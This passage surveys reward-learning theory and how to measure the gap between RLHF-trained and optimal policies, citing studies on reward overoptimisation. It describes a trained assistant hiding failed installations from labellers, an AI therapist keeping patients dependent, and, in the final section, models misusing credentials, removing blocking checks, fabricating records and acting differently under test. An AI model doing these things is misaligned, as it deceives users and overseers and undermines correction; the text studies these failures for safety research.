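The sample-size bounds shrink as labellers answer more questions, but this depends on the answers following the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward R. If people answer on some other basis, R̂ still converges as the data grows, but to a function other than R. The gap then approaches the true return lost by a policy that is optimal for that function, and more labels of the same kind cannot reduce this loss.

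### People see only part of what happened

A person who rates an AI assistant's work often sees only a log or a summary of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a labeller who sees part of each episode, forms a belief about the rest, and compares episodes by their expected return under that belief. Let J_obs(π) be the average return the labeller expects after seeing part of what π does. If the same events always look the same to the labeller, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons produces a policy that maximises J_obs instead of J_R. The result also covers DPO.

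Let E⁺(π) be the average amount by which the labeller overestimates episodes from π, counting zero for episodes that the labeller does not overestimate, and let E⁻(π) be the same for underestimation. Then J_obs(π) = J_R(π) + E⁺(π) − E⁻(π), and the gap is

gap(π̂) = [ J_obs(π*) − J_obs(π̂) ] + [ E⁺(π̂) − E⁺(π*) ] + [ E⁻(π*) − E⁻(π̂) ]

The first bracket is never positive, because π̂ maximises J_obs. A gap can therefore exist only if people overestimate π̂ by more than they overestimate π*, or underestimate π̂ by less than they underestimate π*. Lang and colleagues call the first case *deceptive inflation* if π̂ also looks better than π*. They call the second *overjustification*, because the policy gives up true return to look better.

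The comparison with π* is necessary because people may overestimate an optimal policy or underestimate one that is far from optimal.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. The labeller reads only the log. Installing the drivers alone is worth 1, and installing both is worth 11. A failed CUDA installation makes the total −4 if the log shows the error and −5 if the assistant hides it. When only the drivers appear in the log, the labeller thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant hid a failure. The figures in the table are for a CUDA installation that succeeds half the time.

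| After installing the drivers | True return | Return as the labeller sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training picks the last option, and the gap is 0.5. If a hidden failure were worse than a visible one by 95 instead of 1, the gap would be 47.5, and training would still favour hiding errors as long as labellers suspected it less than 5% of the time.

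A labeller's suspicion can also create a gap. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the drivers, and the labeller thinks there is a 90% chance that a silent log conceals a failure. Stopping is worth 1, but the labeller values it at −4.4. The trained policy therefore tries to install CUDA with full logging, which is worth −2.5 but shows the labeller that no failure is concealed. The gap is 3.5.

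A natural remedy is to tell the learner what labellers can see and what they believe about the rest. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated settings where ordinary RLHF had failed. The policy became optimal in three of them, though in one of those only by luck. In the fourth, it still hid errors. A successful installation there looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the labels determine only an average of the rewards for the two cases. The learner can raise one reward and lower the other without contradicting any label. When no such ambiguity exists, small mistakes about the labeller's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

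Sometimes no answers the labeller could give would help an ordinary learner. Suppose an agent can choose a, b or c, the labeller can't tell b from c, and an attempt at c occasionally ends in a. The learned reward must then give b and c the same value. If that value is higher than a's, the policy chooses b, because b never ends in a. If it is lower, the policy chooses a. In both cases the policy never chooses c, even if c is by far the best.

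### People judge decisions, not the rewards collected

Even people who see everything may not judge a clip by the reward collected in it. Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In one two-step clip it walks towards the goal, and in another it walks away. The total reward is −2 in both clips, so the usual model predicts that people will prefer each equally often, although most people would surely prefer the first.

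In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) assume that people judge a clip by its *regret*, the return its decisions lose compared with optimal behaviour. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second. They cite earlier work in which this assumption fitted a dataset of human preferences better than the usual one.

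An *advantage function* measures how much better an action is than a policy's average. For the optimal policy it is

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Here Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards, and V*(s) is the return from behaving optimally straight away. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. A clip's regret is minus the sum of its advantages, so people prefer clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

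σ( sum of A* over clip 1 − sum of A* over clip 2 )

The learner fits a formula of the same form, but with R̂ in place of A*. With enough data, the R̂ that it treats as a reward function is therefore the optimal advantage function, up to a constant.

If the constant is zero, the mistake does no harm. The highest reward available in every state is then 0, so a policy earns the maximum total of 0 only by taking a best action every time. This is also a case of potential-based shaping, with V* as the potential.

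The constant matters in tasks that can end early, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine it, however many people make. As in the earlier example of the robot and the door, adding too much to every reward can make the policy avoid ever finishing. Subtracting too much can make it end the task in a harmful way. Suppose the robot is three steps from the door and loses 1 per step, and the learned reward is the advantage minus 4. Walking to the door then earns −12. Jumping into a nearby pit ends the task with a true reward of −10, which is an advantage of −7, so it earns −11 under the learned reward. The robot therefore jumps in, and its true return is 7 lower than if it had walked to the door.

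Knox and colleagues reduce the problem by letting clips run on after the task has ended, with a reward fixed at zero for those extra steps. This gives the learner a zero point. They tested the idea in 30 randomly generated gridworlds, small grids in which an agent moves from square to square, with simulated labellers who judged by regret. Including the extra steps greatly improved policies trained on the learned function as a reward. It made little difference to policies that simply took the action with the highest learned advantage, which a constant cannot affect. (The caption of the relevant figure appears to swap the two methods, but the text and the theory agree on this reading.)

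The extra steps push the highest value in each state towards zero but don't quite reach it. The remaining error can add up around a loop, a path that returns to its starting point. If some loop earns a positive total, the policy always avoids ending the task, and if every loop earns a negative total, it always tries to end it. The preprint of the paper, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), compares the two methods in 1,080 runs. Their performance differed in only 75, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted the better method in 73 of those. The two methods performed equally well in the other 1,005 runs, but that doesn't mean there was no gap, since some runs used only 10 comparisons.

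A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned faster when it treated the advantage as a reward than when it used the true reward, because the advantage immediately shows whether an action was good. But choosing the action with the highest learned advantage worked better still and needed no further training.

Developers usually train a chatbot to make each response score highly by itself, without considering its effect on the rest of the conversation. This is short-sighted if labellers judge only the immediate reward, but correct if their judgments already account for where the conversation is heading, as Knox and colleagues suggest.

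### Means scored as ends

People may also reward a state for what it could lead to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that this can produce the worst possible policy. Their example has three states:

- a waiting state, with a reward of 0, which the agent leaves with probability ε at each attempt
- a stepping stone, with a reward of −1, where the agent can stay or move on
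- a goal, with a reward of M, from which the agent returns to the waiting state

A policy's score is its average reward per step. The best policy always moves on and earns ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), which is about 1.12 when M = 20 and ε = 1/15. The worst policy stays on the stepping stone forever and earns −1.

Let V* now be the extra reward that an agent can expect from starting in a state, relative to the best long-run average. Taking the waiting state as zero, V* is 16.8 for the stepping stone and 18.9 for the goal. The stepping stone is almost as valuable as the goal because the goal is one step away. Suppose the learned reward mixes the two functions, with a share w of value:

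R̂ = (1 − w) · R + w · V*

If w is above about 0.13, the policy that maximises R̂ stays on the stepping stone. The goal has a higher learned reward, but the policy would have to wait a long time between visits, whereas on the stepping stone it collects reward at every step. The trained policy earns −1, so the gap is 2.12 and the normalised regret is 1. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, a share of about 0.2% is enough to keep the policy on the stepping stone. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough.

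Ordinary reward learning can produce such a mixture. Suppose people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state where it ends, but the learner assumes they judge it by the reward alone. If people compare single steps from the same starting state, and these comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is V* plus a constant (w = 1). Longer clips contain more actual reward, so they produce a mixture.

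This looks very similar to the regret-based case, but there the optimal policy stayed optimal because an advantage subtracts the value of the state the agent leaves. An agent that stays on the stepping stone therefore gains nothing from that state's expected future return and has an advantage of −2.1 at every step. With a reward that depends only on the current state, nothing is subtracted, so the agent collects reward for the same expected future return at every step it stays there.

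Something similar happened in the 2018 Atari experiments that combined demonstrations with comparisons. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past a ladder to reach a key. The trained agent stayed at the top of the ladder, apparently because the learned reward was high in places that usually lead to success. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that keeps asking patients to resist a compulsion for one minute and never builds up to longer, because a cured patient would stop coming and it would get no more reward.

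In all these cases, the rewarding state is hard to revisit, and a valuable but unrewarding state is easy to revisit. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version for future work. They also expect real learned rewards to be messier than an exact mixture of R and V*.

### One reward for people who disagree

In the remaining case, every labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but labellers have different rewards and the learner fits one function to all of their answers. In the earlier example, where 70% of users prefer X and 30% strongly prefer Y, the *distortion* (the best average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility) is 1.2/0.7, about 1.7.

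Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers one response to another with probability σ(k · difference in utility), so a larger k makes users more consistent. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) finds that when k is large, the best distortion any method can guarantee is about k/2.

A simple example explains this limit. Let k = 10, and let one of a great many responses be special. To 4.8% of users, the special response is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. To everyone else, the special response is worth 0 and each of the others is worth 0.01. The special response then wins half of its comparisons, as does every other response, so no amount of comparison data can reveal which one is special. Without that information, a policy earns about 0.0095 on average, while always giving the special response would earn 0.048, so the distortion is 5, or k/2.

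Votes lose information about how strongly users prefer a response because the probability of choosing it cannot exceed 100%. A utility difference of 0.01 raises that probability from 50% to 52.5%, while a difference of 1 raises it to almost 100%. The second difference is 100 times as large but has only about 20 times the effect. Asking people how strongly they feel might help, but *Distortion of AI Alignment* leaves open whether a little extra information could overcome the limit.

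One method does reach the limit. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, without fitting a single reward. The results for RLHF are worse, and a small example shows how bad they can get. Again let k = 10, and suppose there are three answers to a prompt:

- an excellent answer from a stronger model, worth 1 to everyone
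- a decent answer, worth 0.5 to everyone
- a niche answer, worth 1 to 2% of users and 0 to the rest

Suppose labellers compare the decent and the niche answer only with the excellent one. The decent answer wins 0.7% of the time, because everyone can see it is worse. The niche answer wins 1% of the time, because its few fans find it just as good as the excellent one, so the learned reward ranks it above the decent answer. Suppose also that the reference policy gives these two equally often and never gives the excellent answer. The KL penalty then rules out the excellent answer, and with a small β the trained policy almost always gives the niche one. Users get an average of about 0.02 when the decent answer would have given them 0.5, a distortion of 25.

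With k = 20, the same thing can happen when only 0.01% of users like the niche answer, and the distortion is 5,000. The loss grows exponentially with k, while the best guarantee only doubles, from about 5 to about 10.

This happens because the labellers compared the answers with something the policy cannot give. If they had compared the niche answer directly with the decent one, the decent one would have won 97% of the time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* left open how RLHF performs when the compared responses come from the reference policy. Oko and colleagues have since traced the severe loss to a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. Developers can avoid that mismatch by collecting comparisons of their own model's responses. The limit of k/2 remains even then, because people split evenly on every pair in the construction with the special response.

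### When a small error in the model of choice matters

Nobody has an exact model of how people choose, so it matters how quickly the error in the inferred reward grows with the error in the human model. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small biases in behaviour, if chosen adversarially, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identify assumptions under which the reward error grows at most linearly with the error in the human model, and test these ideas in control tasks with simulated and human data.

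Comparisons can show both kinds of behaviour. Suppose people answer 1% of questions at random and the learner does not account for this. A true difference of 1 between two responses becomes a fitted difference of 0.99, which hardly matters. But even a terrible response wins 0.5% of its comparisons, so no fitted difference can exceed 5.3.

Suppose a policy has to choose between a bold and a careful style without knowing which prompts are dangerous. The bold style is better by 1 on 99% of prompts and worse by 1,000 on the dangerous 1%. Its true return is about 9 lower on average, but its learned reward is 0.9 higher. Increasing the loss on the dangerous prompts widens the gap without limit and leaves the learned reward almost unchanged.

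The error is bounded if rewards have a limited range. If neither the true nor the fitted difference can exceed M, an error of η in the probability of a choice causes an error of at most κη in the difference, where κ is the factor from the sample-size bounds that grows exponentially with M. For M = 1, an error of one percentage point shifts the difference by at most about 0.05, but for M = 10 the bound is too loose to be useful. Christiano and colleagues allow for such mistakes within the model by assuming that labellers answer 10% of questions at random.

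Some errors in the model of human behaviour are harmless at any size. If the learner assumes that people are half as consistent as they are, it infers 2R instead of R, which has the same optimal policies when there is no KL penalty. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate try to specify exactly which errors each standard model of behaviour can tolerate. They also point to earlier work on learners that are wrong about a person's options. For example, a learner that doesn't know the coffee has run out may take someone's drinking tea as evidence that they prefer it.

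A wrong assumption about how far ahead people plan is more dangerous. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person in a gridworld who looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because a better one is too far away to notice. A learner that assumes nearly rational behaviour concludes that the distant reward can't be much better. If the nearby reward is worth 1 and the distant one 10, a policy trained on this conclusion may lose almost 9, and watching the person repeat the choice only strengthens the conclusion. In simulations, using the wrong model of the person harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality did. When the learner knew how the person was irrational, the irrationality sometimes improved inference.

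## Estimating the gap when the true reward is hidden

The gap is the difference between two true returns, and a developer usually knows neither. Partial information still limits it. If some known policy π′ earns more than the trained policy π̂, then

gap(π̂) ≥ J_R(π′) − J_R(π̂)

because the optimal policy earns at least as much as π′. An upper limit is harder to find, since it requires a ceiling on what any policy could earn. On a task worth at most 1, a policy that earns 0.8 has a gap of at most 0.2, but nobody knows the ceiling for essays or advice. Most methods therefore measure a gain over some other policy, which says little about how much better a policy could be.

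### Tasks with a known reward

Researchers can choose a task whose reward they know, hide it from the learner, and use it both to generate feedback and to score the finished policy. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, did this in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. They first trained expert policies on the true reward and took 10,000 short segments of behaviour from different stages of that training. A program then produced six kinds of feedback:

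- ratings from 1 to 10, based on each segment's return
- comparisons of two segments, leaving out near-ties
- demonstrations by the best expert
- corrections, in which the expert starts from the same state and does better
- descriptions, which give the average reward of a cluster of similar states and actions
- preferences between two such clusters

For each kind of feedback, Metz and colleagues fitted a reward model, trained a new policy on it, and compared the policy's true return with the expert's. With error-free feedback, policies trained using some kinds matched the expert in three environments. In other environments, such as Swimmer and Ant, the policies did much worse than ones trained on the true reward.

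The experiment also shows that a reward model's similarity to the true reward is a poor guide to the gap. In Ant, the learned rewards correlated highly with the true reward, but the policies fell well short of the expert. In Humanoid, policies came close to the expert despite low correlations. Moderate noise in the feedback sometimes improved the policy while making the reward model worse.

This design probably underestimates the gap the same method would have with real people. The expert may not be optimal, so the measured distance to it is only a lower bound on the gap. Some segments also come from late stages of the experts' training, so the feedback covers good behaviour that a developer without the true reward might never see. Simulated labellers follow R exactly, except for any errors the researchers think to add.

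### A large reward model as the judge

Language tasks have no built-in reward, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

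Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and G(d) the gain in gold score. The following curves fitted the results:

best-of-n sampling: G(d) = d · (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: G(d) = d · (α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. α describes the initial benefit of optimisation, and β describes how quickly that benefit disappears. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), with height α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = exp(α/β − 1), with height βd.

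For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward under best-of-n peaks at a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 responses. At a divergence of 16, the gain is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction for n up to 60,000.

In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as reward model size increased. With larger reward models, the policy's true reward therefore peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of all sizes barely beat chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at nearly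 the same KL divergence.

The fall from the peak is a lower limit on the gap under the gold reward, because the policy at the peak was better than the final one. The difference between learned and gold scores measures how much the reward model overvalues the trained policy relative to the initial one. Neither figure includes the return of the optimal policy, so neither gives the full gap.

The gold model probably scores the trained policy higher than people would. Gao and colleagues warn that different reward models may be strongly correlated, in which case the gold model would share some of the errors that the policy exploits. Their experiment also leaves out any difference between what labellers choose and what they want.

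### Later versions of the experiment

Researchers have since repeated the design with newer models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the curve for reinforcement learning to methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgements instead of the gold score, and the curve fits them with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

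Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their judge has 70 billion parameters, and their reward models have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons, the highest gold score was close to a + b√(log M), for constants a and b. For the smallest reward model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. Using log M instead of √(log M) worked almost as well for that model, and slightly better when the labels were noisy.

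A simple model explains why the benefit grows so slowly. Suppose the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and every response would be a possible answer to every prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the learner knows nothing about the rest, so it can at best pick the best of those 2M. With a limit K on the KL divergence, the gain over the initial policy is at most

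σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2M) } )

If K is large enough not to matter, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8σ, and 300,000 allow 5.2σ.

In the same model, a gain can be very different from the gap. If there are 10³⁰ possible responses, the best one lies about 11.5σ above the average. A learner with 300,000 comparisons would have a gap of at least 6.3σ, even if it used its data perfectly. This figure is too pessimistic for real reward models, which can estimate the quality of responses they have never seen from their similarity to others. But a curve may level off only because the data has run out, while much better responses remain undiscovered.

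Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool, without training any policies or collecting human labels. They used the gold score to find the peak. A developer has no gold score for deciding when to stop, so the gain in practice would probably be smaller.

This rise and fall also doesn't always happen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites earlier work on selecting among a model's responses, which found that the true reward can instead rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. If R̂ = R + 5, for example, selecting responses with higher R̂ never lowers the average true reward. A developer who has seen no decline therefore can't tell whether the true reward will later peak and fall.

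### Collecting new labels between rounds

Developers often collect labels on the latest policy's responses and train again. The reinforcement learning curve gives a prediction for this. Suppose that k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, that the distances add up, and that α and β stay the same. The total gain is then

k · (d/k) · [ α − β log(d/k) ] = d · (α − β log d + β log k)

The extra gain over a single round is βd · log k, which grows more slowly as k increases. The second round adds 0.69βd and the fourth adds 0.29βd.

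In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated training with a 7-billion-parameter judge and a 410-million-parameter policy. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero at KL divergences above about 200, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high divergences. Most methods gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed a small amount of overoptimisation.

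The best results came from training the reward model on the labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original model each time. A policy that had already overoptimised often failed to recover when training continued from it, even with a better reward model. The comparison used only simulated labels, so it doesn't show how much repeated labelling helps when people make the same mistake in every round.

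### People as judges

Human raters don't share a gold model's flaws, but a reward model trained on human labels can learn the raters' mistakes, which similar raters will then fail to notice. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), people judged summaries from policies at different distances from the original model. Their preference for the summaries rose and then fell as the distance increased, and eventually a higher learned reward went with a lower human preference.

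Raters usually compare the trained policy with a baseline, which shows how much the policy gained over the baseline but not how far the baseline was from the best policy. With a win rate of 90%, the gap may be small if the baseline was already good, or large if it was poor. If a person or another model can produce better responses than π̂, comparing them with π̂'s responses gives a lower bound on the gap.

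Even the gain is hard to estimate from a win rate, because the response with the lower average reward can win most comparisons, as in the earlier example of a policy that cannot read the prompt. Small differences also take many labels to detect. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 1.6 percentage points, so we could not distinguish a true win rate of 51% from a tie.

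The raters may not represent the users. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that RLHF uses raters' judgements in a controlled setting as a stand-in for what users want. It also lists refusing too many requests among the common signs of overoptimisation in early chatbots. A rating is therefore too favourable if the policy has learned to please raters in ways that users dislike.

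### Predicting the human curve before training

Collecting ratings for every policy along a training run is expensive. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate the start of the curve from responses that several people have already rated. They consider the policy from the earlier formula, which multiplies the probability of each response by exp(R̂/β). Let T be the true reward minus its average, and P the learned reward minus its average and divided by its standard deviation. If s measures the strength of the reweighting, then for small s

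true gain ≈ E[TP] · s + ½ · E[TP²] · s²

KL ≈ ½ · s² + ⅓ · E[P³] · s³

where E is an average over the initial policy's responses. Solving the second equation for s and substituting it into the first gives

true gain ≈ A · √KL + B · KL, with A = √2 · E[TP] and B = E[TP²] − ⅔ · E[TP] · E[P³]

This has the same form as the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues, with α = A and β = −B. A depends on the correlation between the two rewards. B shows whether the responses with extreme learned rewards are better or worse than average.

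In the example with responses A, B and C, the learned reward that overrates C gives the coefficients A = −0.015 and B = −0.53. At a KL divergence of 0.1, the formula predicts a loss of 0.058, and the actual loss is 0.044. The first term alone predicts only 0.005. The second term reflects the risk from C, even though C makes up just 1% of responses, because C's learned reward is almost eight standard deviations above the average.

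Choi and colleagues tested the formula on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items and checked the prediction on the rest. For the summaries, the average gain at a KL divergence of 0.1 was 0.215, and the prediction's average error was 0.017, compared with 0.031 without B.

The method works only very close to the initial policy. Choosing the better of two responses already produces a KL divergence of about 0.19, which is outside the tested range. In a separate experiment that used a reward model instead of people as the judge, a policy trained by DPO gained only about half as much as reweighting does at the same divergence. The formula can therefore overestimate the benefit of real training, and it doesn't predict where the peak will be.

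### Tasks with checkable answers

For some tasks, a program can compute the true score without a rater, for example by checking the final answer to a maths problem or running tests on code. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the highest possible average is 1, so a policy that solves 80% of the problems has a gap of at most 0.2 on them. The gap is exactly 0.2 if some policy could solve them all.

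Such a check can reveal that a higher score on another measure doesn't reflect better performance on the task. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a new prompt raised a model's score for matching the expected explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had only copied the expected wording, and it identified defects no more precisely than before.

The result holds only for what the program checks. The measured gap is too small if the tests accept faulty code and too large if they reject correct code. Checking a final answer also doesn't measure whether the explanation is clear. Developers most need a learned reward for tasks without checkable answers, but extending the measured gap to those tasks would require assuming that the reward model is as good on them as on checkable ones.

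### Distances between reward functions

A developer who wants to compare many reward models may not be able to afford a training run for each. An ordinary numerical distance between R̂ and R is misleading because, as shown earlier, rescaling and potential-based shaping can change the numbers without changing the best policy. EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues published in 2021, first removes the shaping:

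C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

Here S, A and S′ are a random state, action and next state, drawn independently, with S and S′ from the same distribution. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R doesn't change C(R), because all the Φ terms cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between C(R) and C(R̂) over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which lies between 0 and 1. Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap in terms of this distance.

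STARC, a family of distances from Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), uses the environment's actual transitions to remove reward differences that don't affect how policies rank. It then rescales both rewards to a standard size and measures the distance between them. The worst-case regret from using R̂ has upper and lower limits proportional to this distance, so a large distance guarantees that using R̂ to choose between some pair of policies would lose a lot of true return.

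With one prompt, the argument for the upper limit is short. Subtract from each reward its plain average over all responses, and divide the result by its length as a vector. Call the two results u for R and û for R̂, and let m be the distance between them. If R has length ℓ after its average is removed, and π̂ is optimal under R̂, then

gap(π̂) = ℓ · u·(π* − π̂) ≤ ℓ · (u − û)·(π* − π̂) ≤ √2 · ℓ · m

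The first inequality holds because π* can't score higher than π̂ under û. The second holds because two probability distributions are never more than √2 apart. The table shows the bound for the three learned rewards from the earlier example.

| Learned reward of A, B, C | Distance m | Bound on the gap | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 1.5 | 1.97 | 2.09 | 1 |
| 0.8, 0.9, 0 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.2 |
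| 15, 13, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unlike accuracy on the data, the distance puts the three learned rewards in the right order, because it gives each response equal weight. EPIC with equal weights would be exactly half of m here. If EPIC instead weights responses by their frequency in the data, the distances for the first two learned rewards are 0.73 and 0.63, although one gap is five times the other.

These distances require the true reward, so *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, by Wang, Ou and colleagues, considers them impractical for most real tasks. Researchers can use them to test reward-learning methods where R is known. They can also measure the distance between two learned rewards, but that distance would be zero if both reward models had the same error.

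### Benchmarks for reward models

Reward-model benchmarks such as RewardBench use comparisons in place of R. They measure how often a reward model correctly ranks pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. The score takes little compute but depends on which responses the pairs include. People also disagree about which response is better. The labellers for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. A reward model that agrees with such labellers as often as they agree with each other may still have errors that training will exploit.

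Evidence that such scores predict the quality of the trained policy is mixed. Gao and colleagues found weak support for the idea that reward models with the same loss on unseen comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of data. In the experiments described earlier, reward variance predicted early progress better than accuracy did, and even the adjusted accuracy of Shang and colleagues was a weak predictor. A high benchmark score can rule out some poor reward models, but it can't be converted into an estimate of the gap.

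Wang and colleagues score a reward model by how it ranks whole policies. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the expert's action values from the preferred behaviour in a set of comparisons.
2. Train a starting policy to copy the rejected behaviour.
3. Improve this policy in small steps, each time giving more probability to actions with high expert values, and save several of the resulting policies.
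4. Estimate the return of each saved policy under the candidate reward, and calculate the rank correlation between these returns and the order in which the policies appeared.

The theory guarantees that each policy is better than the last under the true reward R, so the policies can be ordered without knowing R. This guarantee requires exact updates and assumes that all the preferred behaviour comes from one expert who is optimal under R. If the expert is mediocre, a reward model can get a lower score for correctly ranking better behaviour above the expert's.

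The score can also miss the most serious errors. Suppose the rejected behaviour is nearly always response B and the preferred behaviour is response A. The saved policies then move gradually from B to A, and the learned reward, which is 0.9 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.5 for C, ranks all the saved policies correctly. This reward gets a perfect score of 1, but a policy trained on it picks C and has a gap of 1. The test cannot detect the error because none of the saved policies ever gives C.

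### A probability distribution for the gap

Daniel Brown and Scott Niekum proposed a different approach in 2018. Many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations, so their method calculates the gap for each of a large sample of them and reports a value near the top of the range. It starts with a prior distribution over reward functions and a model of how the expert chooses actions. Bayes' rule combines these with the demonstrations into a posterior distribution, which gives more probability to rewards that explain the expert's behaviour well. For each reward function r drawn from the posterior, the gap of the policy π̂ is

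g(r) = max over π of J_r(π) − J_r(π̂)

Given the demonstrations and the assumptions, the gap has a 95% chance of being below the 95% quantile of g(r). A limited sample only estimates this quantile, so the method also allows for sampling error. With 100 sampled rewards, for example, the second-largest gap has a 96% chance of being at or above the 95% quantile.

The same calculation works for comparisons. Suppose a policy always gives response A rather than response B, and the posterior for B's reward minus A's is a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 0.5. The gap is zero if A is better and equals this difference if B is better. B is better with probability 16%, and the gap has a mean of 0.04 and a 95% quantile of 0.32.

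Adding a response C that nobody has rated raises the 95% quantile to 1.64, if C's reward relative to A has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independent of B. Almost all of this value comes from the prior for C, so a narrower prior would give a smaller bound without any new evidence. Most of a language model's possible responses are unrated, like C.

If the prior and the model of human choice are right, the quantile will usually exceed the true gap, by design. If either is wrong, the quantile can be far too low, because the posterior may assign almost no probability to the true reward. The method also requires finding the best policy for every sampled reward. This is possible in a small gridworld, but a large language model would need a full training run for each sample, and even that would not guarantee finding the best policy.

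### Published rates of misbehaviour

AI developers have no estimate of J_R(π*) for their models and mostly look for specific failures instead. In a post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests, monitoring of real use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. Each can find failures in a trained policy, but none compares the policy's true return with that of the best possible policy.

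The fixed tests for GPT-6.2 cover, among other things, whether the model gets around restrictions, misleads users about obstacles, or takes destructive actions. Failure rates on these tests can be higher or lower than in real use, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. OpenAI expected this to make models look safer than they are. But in one study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test results still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though the test rates did not match the rates in real use.

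Monitoring covers real tasks but tends to undercount failures. Monitors miss some failures, rare ones may take a long time to appear, and when a safeguard blocks an action, observers can't see what the model would have done next. OpenAI also notes that its internal use reflects the work of its own researchers and may not resemble other settings.

The searching agents change tasks and try again until something goes wrong. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. These findings prove that a failure is possible, but their frequency is a poor guide to how often failures happen in ordinary use, because the agents look for the conditions that cause them.

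A failure rate measures only part of the gap, even when it is accurate. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of failures and reports them in 0.3% of tasks, so the true rate is 0.5%. If each failure lowers true reward by 20 units, failures reduce the average return by 0.1. If the model's ordinary responses are also worth 0.2 less than the best possible ones, the gap is about 0.3, and two thirds of it comes from ordinary responses that no monitor would flag. Changes in the reported rate are also ambiguous. If it falls to 0.15% the next year, failures may have halved, or the true rate may be unchanged and the monitor may be catching only 30% of failures.
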